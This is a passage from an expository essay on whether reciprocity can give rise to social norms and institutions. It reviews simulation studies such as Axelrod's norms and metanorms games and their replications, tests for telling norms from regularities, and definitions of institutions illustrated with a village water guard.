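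To explain that, a modeller would have to let each individual have their own rule. García and Traulsen describe a simulation by Xu and colleagues that did this. It combined 16 judging rules with 4 ways of acting on reputations, for a total of 64 strategies, and cooperation collapsed. Two people who act the same way but judge differently earn the same, so copying the successful does not favour either judging rule. The rules drift at random until reputations no longer protect those who help. According to García and Traulsen, later simulations with more complex rules had the same result.

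This is evidence against the idea that indirect reciprocity can emerge from memory, payoffs and copying alone. Something else might keep the judging rules stable, such as disapproval of people who judge badly or competition between groups. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (2019) says that perhaps the more fundamental question is whether norms shared by a whole population can evolve from individual moral beliefs at all. Direct reciprocity avoids this difficulty because it needs no shared judgements.

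### Too many stable outcomes

Even between two households, reciprocity can support many different arrangements. Suppose the Millers lend every time and the Smiths lend only every other time, and if either breaks this pattern, both stop lending for good. The Millers average 0.5 per round and the Smiths 2.5. This is unfair, but both do better than the 0 they would get without lending. If w is above about 0.77, neither can gain by breaking the pattern.

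Equal lending and never lending are both just as stable at that value of w. Game theorists have proved many general results of this kind, known as folk theorems. According to Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* (2022), almost any arrangement that gives everyone more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium if people care enough about the future, know enough about what others have done, and don't know when their dealings will end. Boyd and colleagues add that if people can also punish each other, repetition can stabilise "virtually any behavior", including spite.

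Lehmann and colleagues accept that reciprocity therefore doesn't let us predict what people will do. They think reciprocity turns conflicts of interest into coordination problems. The Millers and the Smiths now face much the same problem as the drivers in the narrow lane, except that they prefer different equilibria.

So a modeller who derives lending from reciprocity has shown that lending is possible, but must still explain why the households ended up lending. In a simulation, whether they do depends on the starting state and on how the agents learn or copy each other, both of which the modeller chooses.

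### Larger groups

Reciprocity between two households can target a refuser, because a household that stops lending to the refuser hurts no one else. In a larger group this may be impossible. Suppose the 31 households clear a drainage ditch together every spring. Each household puts in effort worth 1 and produces benefits worth 3, which all 31 share equally. If the others respond to one shirker by staying home the next year, everyone's fields flood.

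Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied this problem in 1988 with a version of tit-for-tat for groups, in which a member works in the first year and then continues as long as enough others worked the year before. They found that such reciprocity becomes much harder to start as groups grow.

Stability is not the main difficulty. If everybody works only as long as everybody else does, a household earns 2 a year by working, or 2.9 once and then nothing by shirking. Working is better if w is above 0.31, and this threshold rises only to 1/3 in an extremely large group.

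But such a strict strategy can rarely get started in a large group. If nine households in ten follow it and groups form at random, a follower in a group of two has a 90 per cent chance of a willing partner, while in a group of 31 the chance that the other 30 are all willing is 4 per cent. Even if all 31 are willing, one absence is enough to end the arrangement. If each household has a 1 per cent chance each year of missing the work through illness, at least one will miss it in about 27 per cent of years.

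A more tolerant strategy, under which people continue if at least 20 others worked, survives illness but also lets households shirk for years without consequences.

Boyd and colleagues later found a flaw in the 1988 analysis, which assumed that the chance of any one group member being a reciprocator doesn't depend on how many others are. In real populations, related reciprocators tend to cluster, so some groups contain many of them and most contain none. When they corrected for this in a model of hunter-gatherer bands, reciprocity could spread under a wider range of conditions, but it still required small groups and degrees of relatedness at the high end of the estimates. Even then, only tolerant strategies were likely to spread, and reciprocators remained a minority. They conclude that punishment of non-cooperators explains high levels of cooperation better than this kind of reciprocity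 does.

### Do societies adapt reciprocity to their size?

Lehmann and colleagues reply that people can change the situation. The 31 households could divide the ditch into sections and assign each to four neighbours who can see whether the others are digging. They could keep a list of who turned up, or pay someone to collect fines. Under each arrangement, what happens to shirkers later depends on what they do now, which is all that reciprocity requires in Lehmann and colleagues' broad sense.

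They compare five types of society, from mobile foragers to liberal democracies. Foragers live in small bands where everyone can see what everyone else does, so personal reciprocity and joint sanctions are enough. Horticulturalists have gardens and irrigation to maintain, and some of them have local leaders, or "Big Men", with a limited power to coerce. In farming societies people can no longer remember every face and favour, and private property and stronger leaders appear. Lehmann and colleagues predict that as societies become more complex, they need more of four things:

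- smaller groups nested within larger ones
- local information and enforcement
- central enforcement with the power to coerce
- formal rules

This is a good answer to the claim that reciprocity cannot work in a large society, but a weaker one to Boyd and Richerson, who asked how reciprocity gets started. Lehmann and colleagues themselves say that a large number of disorganised strangers will probably end up close to the worst equilibrium, and that people escape it by devising rules, or "institutions". If reciprocity works on a large scale because of institutions, anyone deriving institutions from reciprocity can't assume that it already works on that scale. The process would have to go in steps, with reciprocity in a small group producing a rule that lets it work in a slightly larger one. Lehmann and colleagues describe a historical sequence of this kind but don't simulate it.

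Large-scale cooperation doesn't seem to require central institutions. Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2022), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, describe societies without such institutions in which hundreds of people fight together or build barriers dozens of kilometres long for driving game. In five Tsimane communities in Bolivia, reciprocal exchange had a large effect on cooperation that did not depend on kinship or on living close together. But these societies also have norms, which parents teach to small children and people enforce with gossip, criticism and sometimes fines. The evidence therefore shows that reciprocity and norms can work without a state, but not that reciprocity came first.

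### Diau's three stages

Diau's framework is meant to supply the steps from favours through shared expectations to fixed rules.

**Reciprocal dynamics.** In the first stage, agents need three capacities, which Diau (2025), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange*, defines more fully:

1. *Individual recognition* is the ability to tell partners apart and remember past dealings with each.
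2. *Reciprocal credence* is an estimate of how likely a partner is to return a favour, which the agent revises with experience.
3. *Cost–return sensitivity* is the ability to notice when an exchange has become one-sided and to give less.

Diau cites studies of apes and small children as evidence that these capacities don't depend on institutions. For instance, chimpanzees return grooming after several days, and 14-month-old children prefer to help people who have behaved helpfully.

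Diau provides no formulas, but in a simple version, each household's credence in a neighbour could be a number p between 0 and 1. The household lends if the expected return, 3p, is more than the 1 unit it gives up, so p must be above 1/3. Each time the neighbour lends, p moves a tenth of the way towards 1, and each time the neighbour refuses, a tenth of the way towards 0.

If two households both start with a credence of 0.5, they lend to each other for ever. If both start at 0.3, they never lend and never find out that the other would have returned the favour. If one starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.3, the first lends and the second refuses. The loan raises the second household's credence to 0.37, while the refusal lowers the first's only to 0.45, so from then on both lend. A run of this model could produce a network of lending partners, but the number of partnerships would depend heavily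 on the starting credences, which the modeller sets.

Diau lets agents base credence on their own dealings, on what they see or hear of others, and on social roles and "normative structures" that lead them to expect cooperation. An agent that uses this third source in the first stage already has the norms that the second stage is meant to produce, so a modeller would have to leave it out until the simulation has generated some roles and norms.

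**Norm stabilisation.** As agents adjust to their partners, their behaviour is expected to converge. Diau represents the result as a "normative macrostate", the frequency of cooperative and uncooperative interactions across the population. The agents can't see this macrostate and respond only to what happens to them.

This is a macrostate in the ordinary sense, much like the share of households that lend, and a simulation could certainly generate one. Whether it is a norm is less clear. If 90 per cent of requests succeed because each pair of households has its own history of favours, nobody need expect anything of a stranger or mind when two other households fall out. Diau says that shared expectations emerge at this stage, but the macrostate counts actions, and the same count could go with very different expectations. (There are tests for telling a norm from a mere regularity.)

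The design also has no way to extend expectations beyond people who have dealt with each other. According to the companion paper, the framework covers partners in small groups but does not yet explain third-party punishment or reputations that spread through a population. Indirect reciprocity depends on these mechanisms, and to model them, the modeller usually has to supply a rule for how agents judge one another.

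**Institutional construction.** In the third stage, people turn stable expectations into written rules, formal roles or records. Diau gives the example of ancient Mesopotamia, where temples collected grain as a standard contribution and redistributed it for rituals or famine relief. Diau also sees money and credit as extensions of reciprocity. In the simulation, the modeller writes each institution by hand as an "institutional constraint" that all agents can see, and these constraints "do not evolve from agent behavior".

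In the village, households might come to return most tools within three days, and the modeller would then add a rule requiring this. Nothing in the program connects the rule to the habit. The modeller could equally have added a two-day rule, or one the villagers would never have accepted.

Diau gives a reason why people would want rules. Informal reciprocity relies on people knowing each other well, and it becomes fragile and can turn coercive as a society grows. This agrees with what Boyd and Richerson found. But a village that would benefit from a rule doesn't necessarily get one, and those who would gain most from making the rules may want different ones. Diau discusses how power shapes who gives first and who expects more, but leaves it out of the model for now.

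Diau's paper reports no simulation runs, so its framework has not yet derived anything. Other models give good reason to think the first stage would work, since lending between pairs can emerge from memory, repeated meetings and a learning rule. They give much less support to the second stage, because cooperation tends to collapse when individuals can choose their own judging rules. The third stage could not derive an institution even if it ran perfectly. To change that, a modeller would at least have to let the agents propose rules and refuse to obey them.

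## Telling a norm from a mere regularity

Suppose a run of the village program ends with 28 of the 31 households lending their tools. They might lend because they always have, because lending benefits them, or because the neighbours would shun anyone who stopped. Lending is a norm only in the third case, but the count is 28 in all three.

### Habit, convention and norm

A habit is an individual's tendency to repeat what they did before in the same situation. People follow a convention because others do, whereas a norm persists because members of a group react when someone follows or breaks it. For a behavior to be a norm, the group must also have been able to settle on something else.

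Each can exist without the other two. Every one of the 31 households might hang its ladder under the eaves at night out of its own habit, and none would change if the others stopped. A visitor from abroad who keeps left in the narrow lane, despite a lifelong habit of keeping right, is following the village's convention. The lane has no norm if the villagers would be surprised by a driver on the wrong side but wouldn't hold it against the driver.

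*An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) gives an example of a norm that is neither a habit nor a convention. In 1804, Aaron Burr challenged Alexander Hamilton to a duel. The night before it, Hamilton wrote down five reasons to refuse, among them his principles, his family and his debts. He fought anyway, because he thought refusing would end his usefulness in public life, and Burr killed him. Hamilton was responding to how other people would react, not acting from habit, and duelling did not help the two men coordinate on anything.

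A regularity can also turn into a norm. Axelrod imagines an accent that signals good breeding. People with the accent get better treatment, so others learn it, and once nearly everyone speaks that way, people look down on anyone who doesn't.

It can be impossible to tell a convention from a norm by watching what people do. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010) models a beach where one group prefers swimsuits and another prefers to be naked, but everyone cares more about matching the people they meet. The table gives the payoffs for someone who prefers a swimsuit, if the preference is worth 1 and matching is worth 2. In one version people gain by matching, and in the other they suffer disapproval when they don't.

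| | Matching pays | Not matching brings disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Wears a swimsuit among people in swimsuits | 3 | 1 |
| Goes naked among naked people | 2 | 0 |
| Wears a swimsuit among naked people | 1 | −1 |
| Goes naked among people in swimsuits | 0 | −2 |

Every number in the right-hand column is 2 lower than the number beside it. People in the model imitate whoever does better, so subtracting 2 from everybody doesn't change whom they imitate, and the two beaches have exactly the same history. To find out which beach has disapproval, somebody would have to intervene, for example by preventing people from showing disapproval.

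### Three tests

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a definition of norms that relies on such interventions. It builds on *In search of animal normativity* (2024), in which Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues wanted to look for norms among animals without first settling which mental abilities a norm requires. They look for "normative regularities", patterns of conformity that a community maintains socially. Individuals stick to such a pattern because of how others respond when they conform or fail to, so copying alone doesn't count. The response can be a punishment or a reward, from the injured party or a bystander.

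Anagnou and Salge break social maintenance down into three conditions. Agents must be able to affect one another, each must act as if something is at stake for it, and others must be able to improve or worsen that stake. They also require that similar communities can settle on different regularities. This gives three tests for any group of agents:

- **Regularity test.** The modeller measures whether the agents become more alike in the behaviour in question. If a share p of households lend, the variance is p(1 − p), so it falls from 0.25 when half of them lend to 0.09 when nine in ten do.
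- **Maintenance test.** The modeller takes away the agents' means of affecting each other's stakes and checks whether the regularity disappears. If it survives, it may still be a norm, provided that the same community maintained it earlier and its members have since internalised it.
- **Many-runs test.** The modeller runs the system many times from similar starting conditions and checks whether different runs settle on different behaviour.

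Westra and colleagues give the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at one waterhole. This shared behavior passes the regularity test but fails the maintenance test, because an animal that had never met another would drink there too.

Trading firms race for speed because the first to react to a price change takes the profit. Each firm's speed therefore hurts the others. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated cable cut the round trip for a signal from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Without rivals, no firm would pay for such speed, so the race passes the maintenance test. But it fails the later many-runs test, because firms in every market with this design move toward the fastest speed that technology allows. If some firms agreed to hold back, the first to break the agreement would win, and the others could not punish it. Anagnou and Salge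 call this "social scaffolding", meaning that agents drive each other to an outcome that the structure of their dealings has already fixed.

Their example of a norm among machines comes from a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who had learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices, so the example passes the many-runs test. For the maintenance test, a modeller would stop the algorithms from reacting to each other's prices and see whether the high prices disappear.

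Researchers can't rerun history outside a simulation, but they can treat similar communities as separate runs. Young reports that in a survey of over 300 Indian villages, nearly all landowners and labourers within a village divided the crop on the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why they share the crop, but it doesn't determine each side's share.

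The maintenance test is harder to do in the field. In an experiment that Westra and colleagues describe, researchers gave groups of vervet monkeys pink and blue corn and made one colour taste bad. Each group kept its preference after the bad taste had gone, and young monkeys who moved to a group with the other preference tended to switch. These preferences are regularities, but nobody knows whether residents reward newcomers for switching. Habit could also cause such traditions. Pesendorfer, Gunhold and colleagues (2009), in *The Maintenance of Traditions in Marmosets*, trained six family groups to work an apparatus in alternative ways to test whether individual habit is enough to maintain a tradition.

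### Too broad or too narrow?

Some philosophers think that Westra and colleagues' definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) mentions Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat those that don't march. The crickets do react to non-conformity, but Anagnou and Salge's many-runs test would probably exclude them, because no swarm seems to eat the crickets that march.

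But the same test may exclude too much. The encyclopedia entry suggests that prohibitions of incest and battery may be universal among humans. If every society punishes people who beat their neighbours, and none could have done otherwise, the prohibition isn't a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition. They could reply that societies differ in whom they protect and how they punish offenders, and that those details would count as norms, but it is still odd to deny that the prohibition itself is a norm.

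The many-runs test also needs a lot of runs. If one run in ten would end differently, a modeller who does only ten has a 35 per cent chance of missing the other outcome. The agents must also be able to reach that outcome from similar starting conditions, which is a version of Joshua Epstein's complaint about equilibria.

### Does a norm need an "ought"?

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri sets a stricter standard. In her account, people follow a social norm because they believe others follow it and think they ought to follow it too. Westra and colleagues point out that this seems to require the ability to reason about what others think ought to be the case. The psychologist Michael Tomasello similarly links norms to a capacity for shared intentions, which lets people understand what "we" as a group demand of each other.

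Two villages might both refuse to lend to Carl, who never lends, one because people consider him a bad partner and the other because they think he has done wrong. Bicchieri would find a norm only in the second village, but both could pass all three tests. Some researchers think that punishment by bystanders would reveal the difference, since a bystander has lost nothing and so isn't just defending their own interests. This evidence is useful but not conclusive. A bystander might avoid Carl because he would be a bad partner for them too, and the encyclopedia entry notes that people's willingness to punish on behalf of others varies between cultures.

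The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes a middle position. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, summarise her account as three elements: people behave in ways that win approval, they react to each other's behaviour, and they comment on it in words such as "should". In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes replies that the first two are enough for an implicit norm, while an explicit norm also needs commentary and therefore language. On this view the vervet monkeys could have implicit norms.

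Researchers can apply a behavioural definition even to simulated agents that are little more than a list of numbers. But Parsons and other theorists who explain behaviour by norms usually mean that people feel bound by them, and passing the three tests doesn't show how that feeling arises. To derive a norm in Bicchieri's sense, a modeller would have to give the agents beliefs about what others approve of and let those beliefs change with experience. *Social norm change* (2024) describes a similar approach by Sergey Gavrilets and colleagues, which combines the payoffs from following a norm with changing beliefs.

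### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986, Axelrod proposed a behavioural definition, under which a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen not to. This makes a norm a matter of degree, so it can grow or decay during a simulation.

His model has 20 agents, each with two traits. Boldness is how willing an agent is to defect, for example by cheating in an exam. Vengefulness is the chance that an agent punishes a defector it has seen. Each trait takes one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, which the program draws at random at the start.

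Each agent gets four opportunities to defect. Each time, the program draws a number S between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given agent would see the defection. The agent knows S and defects if S is lower than its boldness. The table shows the payoffs and the score of an agent Axelrod calls Lee, who has a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7.

| Event | Payoff each time | Number of times | Lee's total |
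|---|---|---|---|
| Lee defects | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Somebody punishes Lee | −9 | 1 | −9 |
| Somebody else defects | −1 | 36 | −36 |
| Lee punishes a defector | −2 | 9 | −18 |
| | | | **−60** |

The program then makes a new generation. Agents who score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring with the same traits, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. The population stays at 20. Each agent's traits are stored as six binary digits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, so the whole population averages slightly more than one mutation per generation. Axelrod also describes this process as people imitating those who do better.

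Since agents compete with each other, their relative scores matter. Suppose everyone else has vengefulness V. A defector gains 3 and costs the others 1 each, which puts it 4 points ahead. It can expect 19·S·V punishments at 9 points each, while each of the others loses 2·S·V on average by punishing. The defector's lead is therefore

4 − 169·S·V

When V is one half, an agent gains by defecting only if the chance of being seen is below about 5 per cent. When V is below about 2.4 per cent, the agent gains even if everybody is watching.

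Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations each. In one run the population ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, so a norm against defecting had partly formed. Two runs ended with little of either trait. The other two ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness.

He explained these as stages of one process. At first, agents are vengeful enough that bold ones score poorly, so boldness falls. Punishers still lose 2 points each time they punish and gain nothing from it, so vengefulness falls next. Once hardly anyone punishes, bold agents score well again, and the norm collapses. The two runs with little of either trait had reached the middle of this process. Almost nobody defected in them, but almost nobody would have punished a defector either, so a modeller who counted only defections would have wrongly concluded that the norm was flourishing.

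### Metanorms

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish offenders. His example is a 1930 lynching in Texas, where the mob burned down a courthouse to kill a black prisoner inside. When a man in the crowd said it was a shame, somebody hit him in the mouth with a bottle.

In the metanorms game, an agent who sees a defection and doesn't punish it can be punished too. The chance of another agent seeing this failure is the same as the chance of the defection being seen. An agent who sees it may punish the non-punisher, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. In all five runs, vengefulness rose, boldness fell and a norm against defecting formed. Axelrod noted that the norm forms this way only if the population starts with enough vengefulness.

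It also depends on an assumption Axelrod called critical, that the same number determines how likely an agent is to punish defectors and to punish those who let them off. If these were separate traits, an agent could do better by giving up only the punishment of non-punishers. Once enough agents had done this, nobody would have a reason to punish defectors. Axelrod guessed that people who get angry at defectors also get angry at those who let them off, but he presented this as a question for research.

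Axelrod also assumes the content of the norm. In his program, agents can punish defection and the failure to punish it, but they cannot punish cooperation. Punishment could stabilise almost any other behaviour too, but the program allows only this one norm. A run can therefore show whether the norm takes hold, but not why a group has this norm rather than another.

### What failed to hold

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both models and ran each of them 1,000 times for a million generations. For the game without metanorms they confirmed Axelrod's conclusion, since the norm nearly always collapsed. For the metanorms game they found the same as Axelrod after 100 generations, but in the long run the norm usually collapsed there too. They then changed one thing at a time:

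| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutations a tenth as frequent | The norm collapses much sooner |
| Punishing non-punishers costs both sides a tenth as much | The norm collapses quickly |
| A random tournament decides who reproduces | The norm collapses quickly and almost always |
| Defecting gains 10 points instead of 3 | The norm holds in almost all runs |

The collapse begins with the norm's success. An agent who sees a defection and lets it pass can expect 18·S·V punishments of 9 points each, but loses only 2 points by punishing the defector. Even if everybody else is fully vengeful (V = 1), punishing is the better choice only when S, the chance of being seen, is above about 1.2 per cent. In a well-behaved population, the few defections that still happen are the ones least likely to be seen, so agents who let them pass rarely get caught. When nobody defects at all,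 vengefulness does not affect anyone's score and drifts at random. If it drifts low enough before the next bold agent appears, that agent prospers.

This also explains why a stronger temptation helps. If everyone else is fully vengeful, an agent with a boldness of 1/7 scores about 1.2 points less than the others per opportunity when defecting gains 3 points, but only about 0.15 less when it gains 10. Slightly bold agents therefore survive longer, and their defections keep punishment going.

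The result with milder punishment is probably the most damaging for Axelrod. In his version, an agent can gain at most 3 points per round by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 by failing to punish. Galán and Izquierdo cite a remark that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

The long runs are less damaging. If a generation stands for a week, 300,000 generations are nearly 6,000 years, and a norm that lasts that long is durable. Galán and Izquierdo reply that the model doesn't specify the length of a generation, and that claiming metanorms can prevent a collapse, rather than just delay it, requires looking at the long run. *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that mutation can take the population from any state to any other, so the starting conditions eventually stop mattering.

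Galán and Izquierdo's own figures turned out to depend on how their program copies agents when all scores are equal. Axelrod's rule gives two offspring to every agent at least one standard deviation above the average. When nobody defects, all agents score zero and the standard deviation is also zero, so they all qualify. The program then copies all 20 agents twice and keeps 20 of the 40 at random, which makes vengefulness drift faster. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* (2010), Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues copied each agent only once in this situation, and the norm collapsed in 13 per cent of their runs, compared with nearly 70 per cent of Galán and Izquierdo's. They also found that rarer mutations don't always hasten the collapse. At half of Axelrod's mutation rate the norm collapsed in 8 runs out of 10, but at a hundredth of his rate it never did.

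How well a norm does also depends on who can see whom. Galán, Łatek and Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed 50 agents on 6,000 different networks. An agent could punish a non-punisher only if both of them had links to the defector and to each other. The norm did better in networks with many such triangles. For a given number of triangles, it did worse when agents had more links, because the extra links gave them more defectors to punish but no more witnesses to their failures to punish.

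Axelrod was right that costly punishment tends to die out when nobody has a reason to punish. His model also shows that metanorms can keep a norm going under some conditions, which include very harsh penalties and a particular way of choosing which agents reproduce. It doesn't show that metanorms generally have this effect.

### How many agents make a norm?

Galán and colleagues counted a norm as established when average boldness was at most 1/7 and average vengefulness at least 6/7. Most studies measure only how many agents behave in a certain way. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) reports that researchers usually consider a norm to have emerged once a predetermined percentage of agents have adopted it. Anagnou and Salge report that this threshold ranges from 35% to 100% across studies.

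This makes results hard to compare. Suppose 5 per cent of agents lend at the start, and the ratio of lenders to refusers grows by a tenth every round. A modeller who sets the threshold at 35 per cent will report that the norm emerged in round 25. One who sets it at 90 per cent will report round 54, and one who sets it at 99 per cent will report round 80. A reader who saw only these figures might think one learning rule works three times as fast as another, although all three figures come from the same run.

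The meaning of a threshold also depends on how many options the agents have. If drivers choose between left and right by tossing coins, about half of them will be on each side, so both would qualify as norms under the 35 per cent threshold. If agents choose among ten names for an object, 35 per cent agreement on one name is far more than chance would produce. A threshold of 100 per cent is almost impossible to meet when agents make mistakes. If each of 1,000 agents errs 1 per cent of the time, all of them will comply in only about one round in 23,000.

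Some researchers say a norm exists once a majority has adopted a strategy and everyone prefers to follow it as long as the others do, a tradition described in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017). This definition is closer to that of a convention, because it doesn't require anybody to react to a breach. Modellers could avoid much of the confusion by publishing the whole adoption curve.

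### Does reciprocity produce norms?

A high cooperation rate alone, such as Diau's "normative macrostate" might record, passes only the regularity test. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* (2014) lists repeated interaction, trust and reputation among the mechanisms that can produce cooperation norms, but evidence that one of them raises cooperation isn't enough to show that a norm has formed.

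To apply the maintenance test to the tool-lending village, a modeller could stop households from taking past refusals into account. If the households play tit-for-tat, those that refuse to lend are then no longer refused in return, so refusal spreads and lending disappears. This lending passes the test because Westra and colleagues count retaliation by the injured party as social maintenance. But if most households lend to anybody, as can happen by drift in García and Traulsen's simulations, there may be no retaliation to remove. Two villages with the same rate of lending can therefore get different results.

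Reciprocity has one advantage over Axelrod's norms game, which is that punishers don't have to make a sacrifice. His agents lose 2 points each time they punish a defector, while a household that refuses to lend to a refuser keeps what it would have lent. Axelrod makes a similar point about promises. If few people keep their word, it is in your interest to deal with those who do and avoid the rest, so promise-breakers suffer without anybody making a sacrifice to punish them. He thinks reputation can start a norm in this way, even when only a few people follow it at first.

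The many-runs test is harder to pass. If half the households start as reciprocators, far more than the roughly 6 per cent that tit-for-tat needs when w is 0.9, almost every run will end in lending. Anagnou and Salge would call this social scaffolding. If only two of the 31 households do, some runs will end in lending and others in refusal, by chance. The households follow the same rules in both cases, and only the modeller's choice of starting point differs. Even when the runs do differ, a village where nobody lends doesn't have a rival norm, because nobody there punishes lending.

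In models of indirect reciprocity, "social norm" often means the rule for judging reputations. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (2021) uses the term this way for the leading eight. When all the agents share such a rule from the start, different runs can't settle on different rules. When whole tribes with different rules compete, runs could settle on different rules, but Stern Judging tends to win, which counts against calling it a norm under the many-runs test.

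A better test of whether reciprocity produces norms would give the agents several workable ways to cooperate. Households might expect their tools back within two days, three days or a week, and refuse to lend again to anyone who takes longer. They would also adjust their expectations to what their neighbours do. Reciprocity would have produced a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition if each simulated village settled on a time limit for returning tools, different villages settled on different limits, and those limits disappeared once households could no longer refuse to lend to late returners. To meet Bicchieri's definition as well, the households would have to come to believe that their neighbours think tools ought to be returned within the limit.

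## Institutions: rules, roles and enforcement

A village can keep to a time limit for borrowed tools without putting anyone in charge, but water is harder to manage this way. Suppose the 31 households irrigate their fields from one channel, and each may open its gate on its own day of the month. A household that also opens its gate at night gets a better crop, and the households downstream may never find out who took their water. So the village appoints a guard, Rosa, who walks the channel at night, fines anyone who takes water out of turn and keeps a third of each fine. *Playing the political game* (Powers, Perret and Currie, 2023) reports that farmers in Spain's *huerta* irrigation systems reward their monitors in the same way.

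Rosa has a role that allows her to do things other villagers may not, and when she retires her successor will be allowed to do them too. Most people would call this an institution, but theorists disagree about what it consists of.

### Three definitions of a water guard

Douglass North compared institutions to the rules of a game, so for him the institution here is the set of rules about turns, fines and the guard's powers. In a letter to Hodgson, North reserved the word "rule" for what courts and similar bodies enforce, and used "norm" for what neighbours enforce. Hodgson thinks this leaves out powerful institutions that no law created, such as caste in India. For him, a rule is an instruction to do Y in circumstances X that people learn from each other, could put into words, and regard as wrong to break. It must also be in use, so the notice appointing Rosa isn't a rule if everybody ignores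 it.

In *Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis*, the economic historian Avner Greif asks why people follow rules. He treats an institution as a combination of publicly known rules, beliefs and behaviour that sustain one another. Each person does best by following the rules, given what they expect others to do, and the resulting behaviour confirms those expectations.

This excludes some beliefs about Rosa. Suppose a night's stolen water is worth 4 to a household, the fine is 12, and Rosa catches each thief half the time when she is out. If she patrols every night, a thief pays 6 in fines on average, so nobody steals. Then she earns nothing from fines, and if she values the sleep she loses on a patrol at 1, she will stay in bed. The belief that Rosa is always out and nobody steals would therefore soon prove false. The expectations that can last are that she patrols two nights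 in three and that there is one theft every two nights on average, because at those rates neither Rosa nor any household can gain by changing.

The philosopher John Searle defines institutions by the statuses people accept. Rosa is the water guard because the villagers accept her as one, not because of anything physical, such as the lantern she carries. Their acceptance gives her the right to collect fines and the duty to patrol.

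The definitions differ on whether extortion can count as an institution. Suppose a strong man beats anyone who opens a gate without paying him. Everyone correctly expects this, and nobody can gain by acting differently, so the arrangement is close to an institution in Greif's sense. It isn't one in Searle's, because nobody thinks the man has a right to the money. Hodgson's definition would cover it only if the villagers came to feel that people ought to pay.

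| Definition | What the institution is | What a simulation would have to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (North, Hodgson) | The shared rules about turns, fines and the guard's powers | Rules that agents learn from each other, follow, and hold each other to |
| Equilibrium (Greif) | Rules, beliefs and behaviour that sustain each other | Expectations about thefts and patrols that prove correct and give nobody a reason to deviate |
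| Status (Searle) | A position that exists because people accept it | Agents who grant the guard powers they deny to others, and grant them to her successor too |

A modeller could test for a status by replacing the person who holds it. The payments stop if a weak man without a dog takes the bully's place, but the villagers go on paying fines if an equally weak man succeeds Rosa, because they were responding to her office and not her strength.

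In 2014, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala tried to combine the three definitions by describing institutions as "rules in equilibrium". Rules alone don't explain why people follow some of them and ignore others, and an equilibrium without a rule could also be a pattern among animals. In their combined definition, an institution is a rule that people have reason to follow as long as others do. They think this covers statuses too, because calling Rosa the water guard is shorthand for the rules about what she may do and how others should treat her.

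Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, replies that they have explained how institutions work but not defined them. A definition only has to pick out the right things, as biologists can pick out mammals by how they feed their young, without mentioning lungs or warm blood. Hodgson also thinks it is a mistake to define a thing by its outcomes, and an equilibrium is an outcome. Just as a bird is still a bird when it isn't flying, a market is still a market during a crash like those of 1929 and 2008.

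Hodgson requires a rule to be in use, so under either definition a simulation has to show that agents keep following it. The difference between the definitions matters when behaviour doesn't settle. Agents who learn by trial and error might never reach Rosa's equilibrium, and thefts and patrols might rise and fall in cycles instead. The village would still have a water guard by Hodgson's definition, which seems right.

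### Paying into a fund or punishing in person

A guard can change the payoffs by fining households that refuse to lend. In the donation game, refusing is better by 1, so a fine of 2 for each refusal makes lending better by 1. Hodgson (2003), in *The Enforcement of Contracts and Property Rights*, uses a fine of 3 to turn another Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which both players do best by cooperating. But somebody has to pay the guard, and every household would rather leave that to the others. Households that do their share of the common work but not of the enforcement are called second-order free-riders. Such agents caused the collapse of Axelrod's norms game.

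Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, compared two ways of dealing with them. In their main example, 100 agents repeatedly get the chance to join a project in random groups of five. A contribution costs 1 and produces 3, which the other four members share. If all five contribute, each ends up with 2, and if nobody does, each gets 0. An agent can also stay out and earn 1. There are five strategies:

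- A contributor joins and contributes, but doesn't punish anyone.
- A free-rider joins and contributes nothing.
- A loner stays out.
- A peer punisher contributes and then fines each free-rider in the group 0.7, at a cost of 0.7 per fine.
- A fund-payer contributes, and before the project starts also pays 0.7 into a punishment fund. Each free-rider then loses 0.7 for every fund-payer in the group.

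Agents copy others who earn more and occasionally switch strategy at random. In some versions, the punishers also fine contributors who do not help with punishment. The table shows the long-run results for a population of 100 when agents always copy success and random switches are very rare.

| Punishment available | Fines for contributors who don't punish? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | No | Fund-payers dominate 14 per cent of the time |
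| Fund only | Yes | Fund-payers dominate permanently |
| Peer punishment only | Yes or no | Peer punishers dominate 94 per cent of the time |
| Both | No | Peer punishers dominate 95 per cent of the time |
| Both | Yes | Fund-payers dominate permanently |

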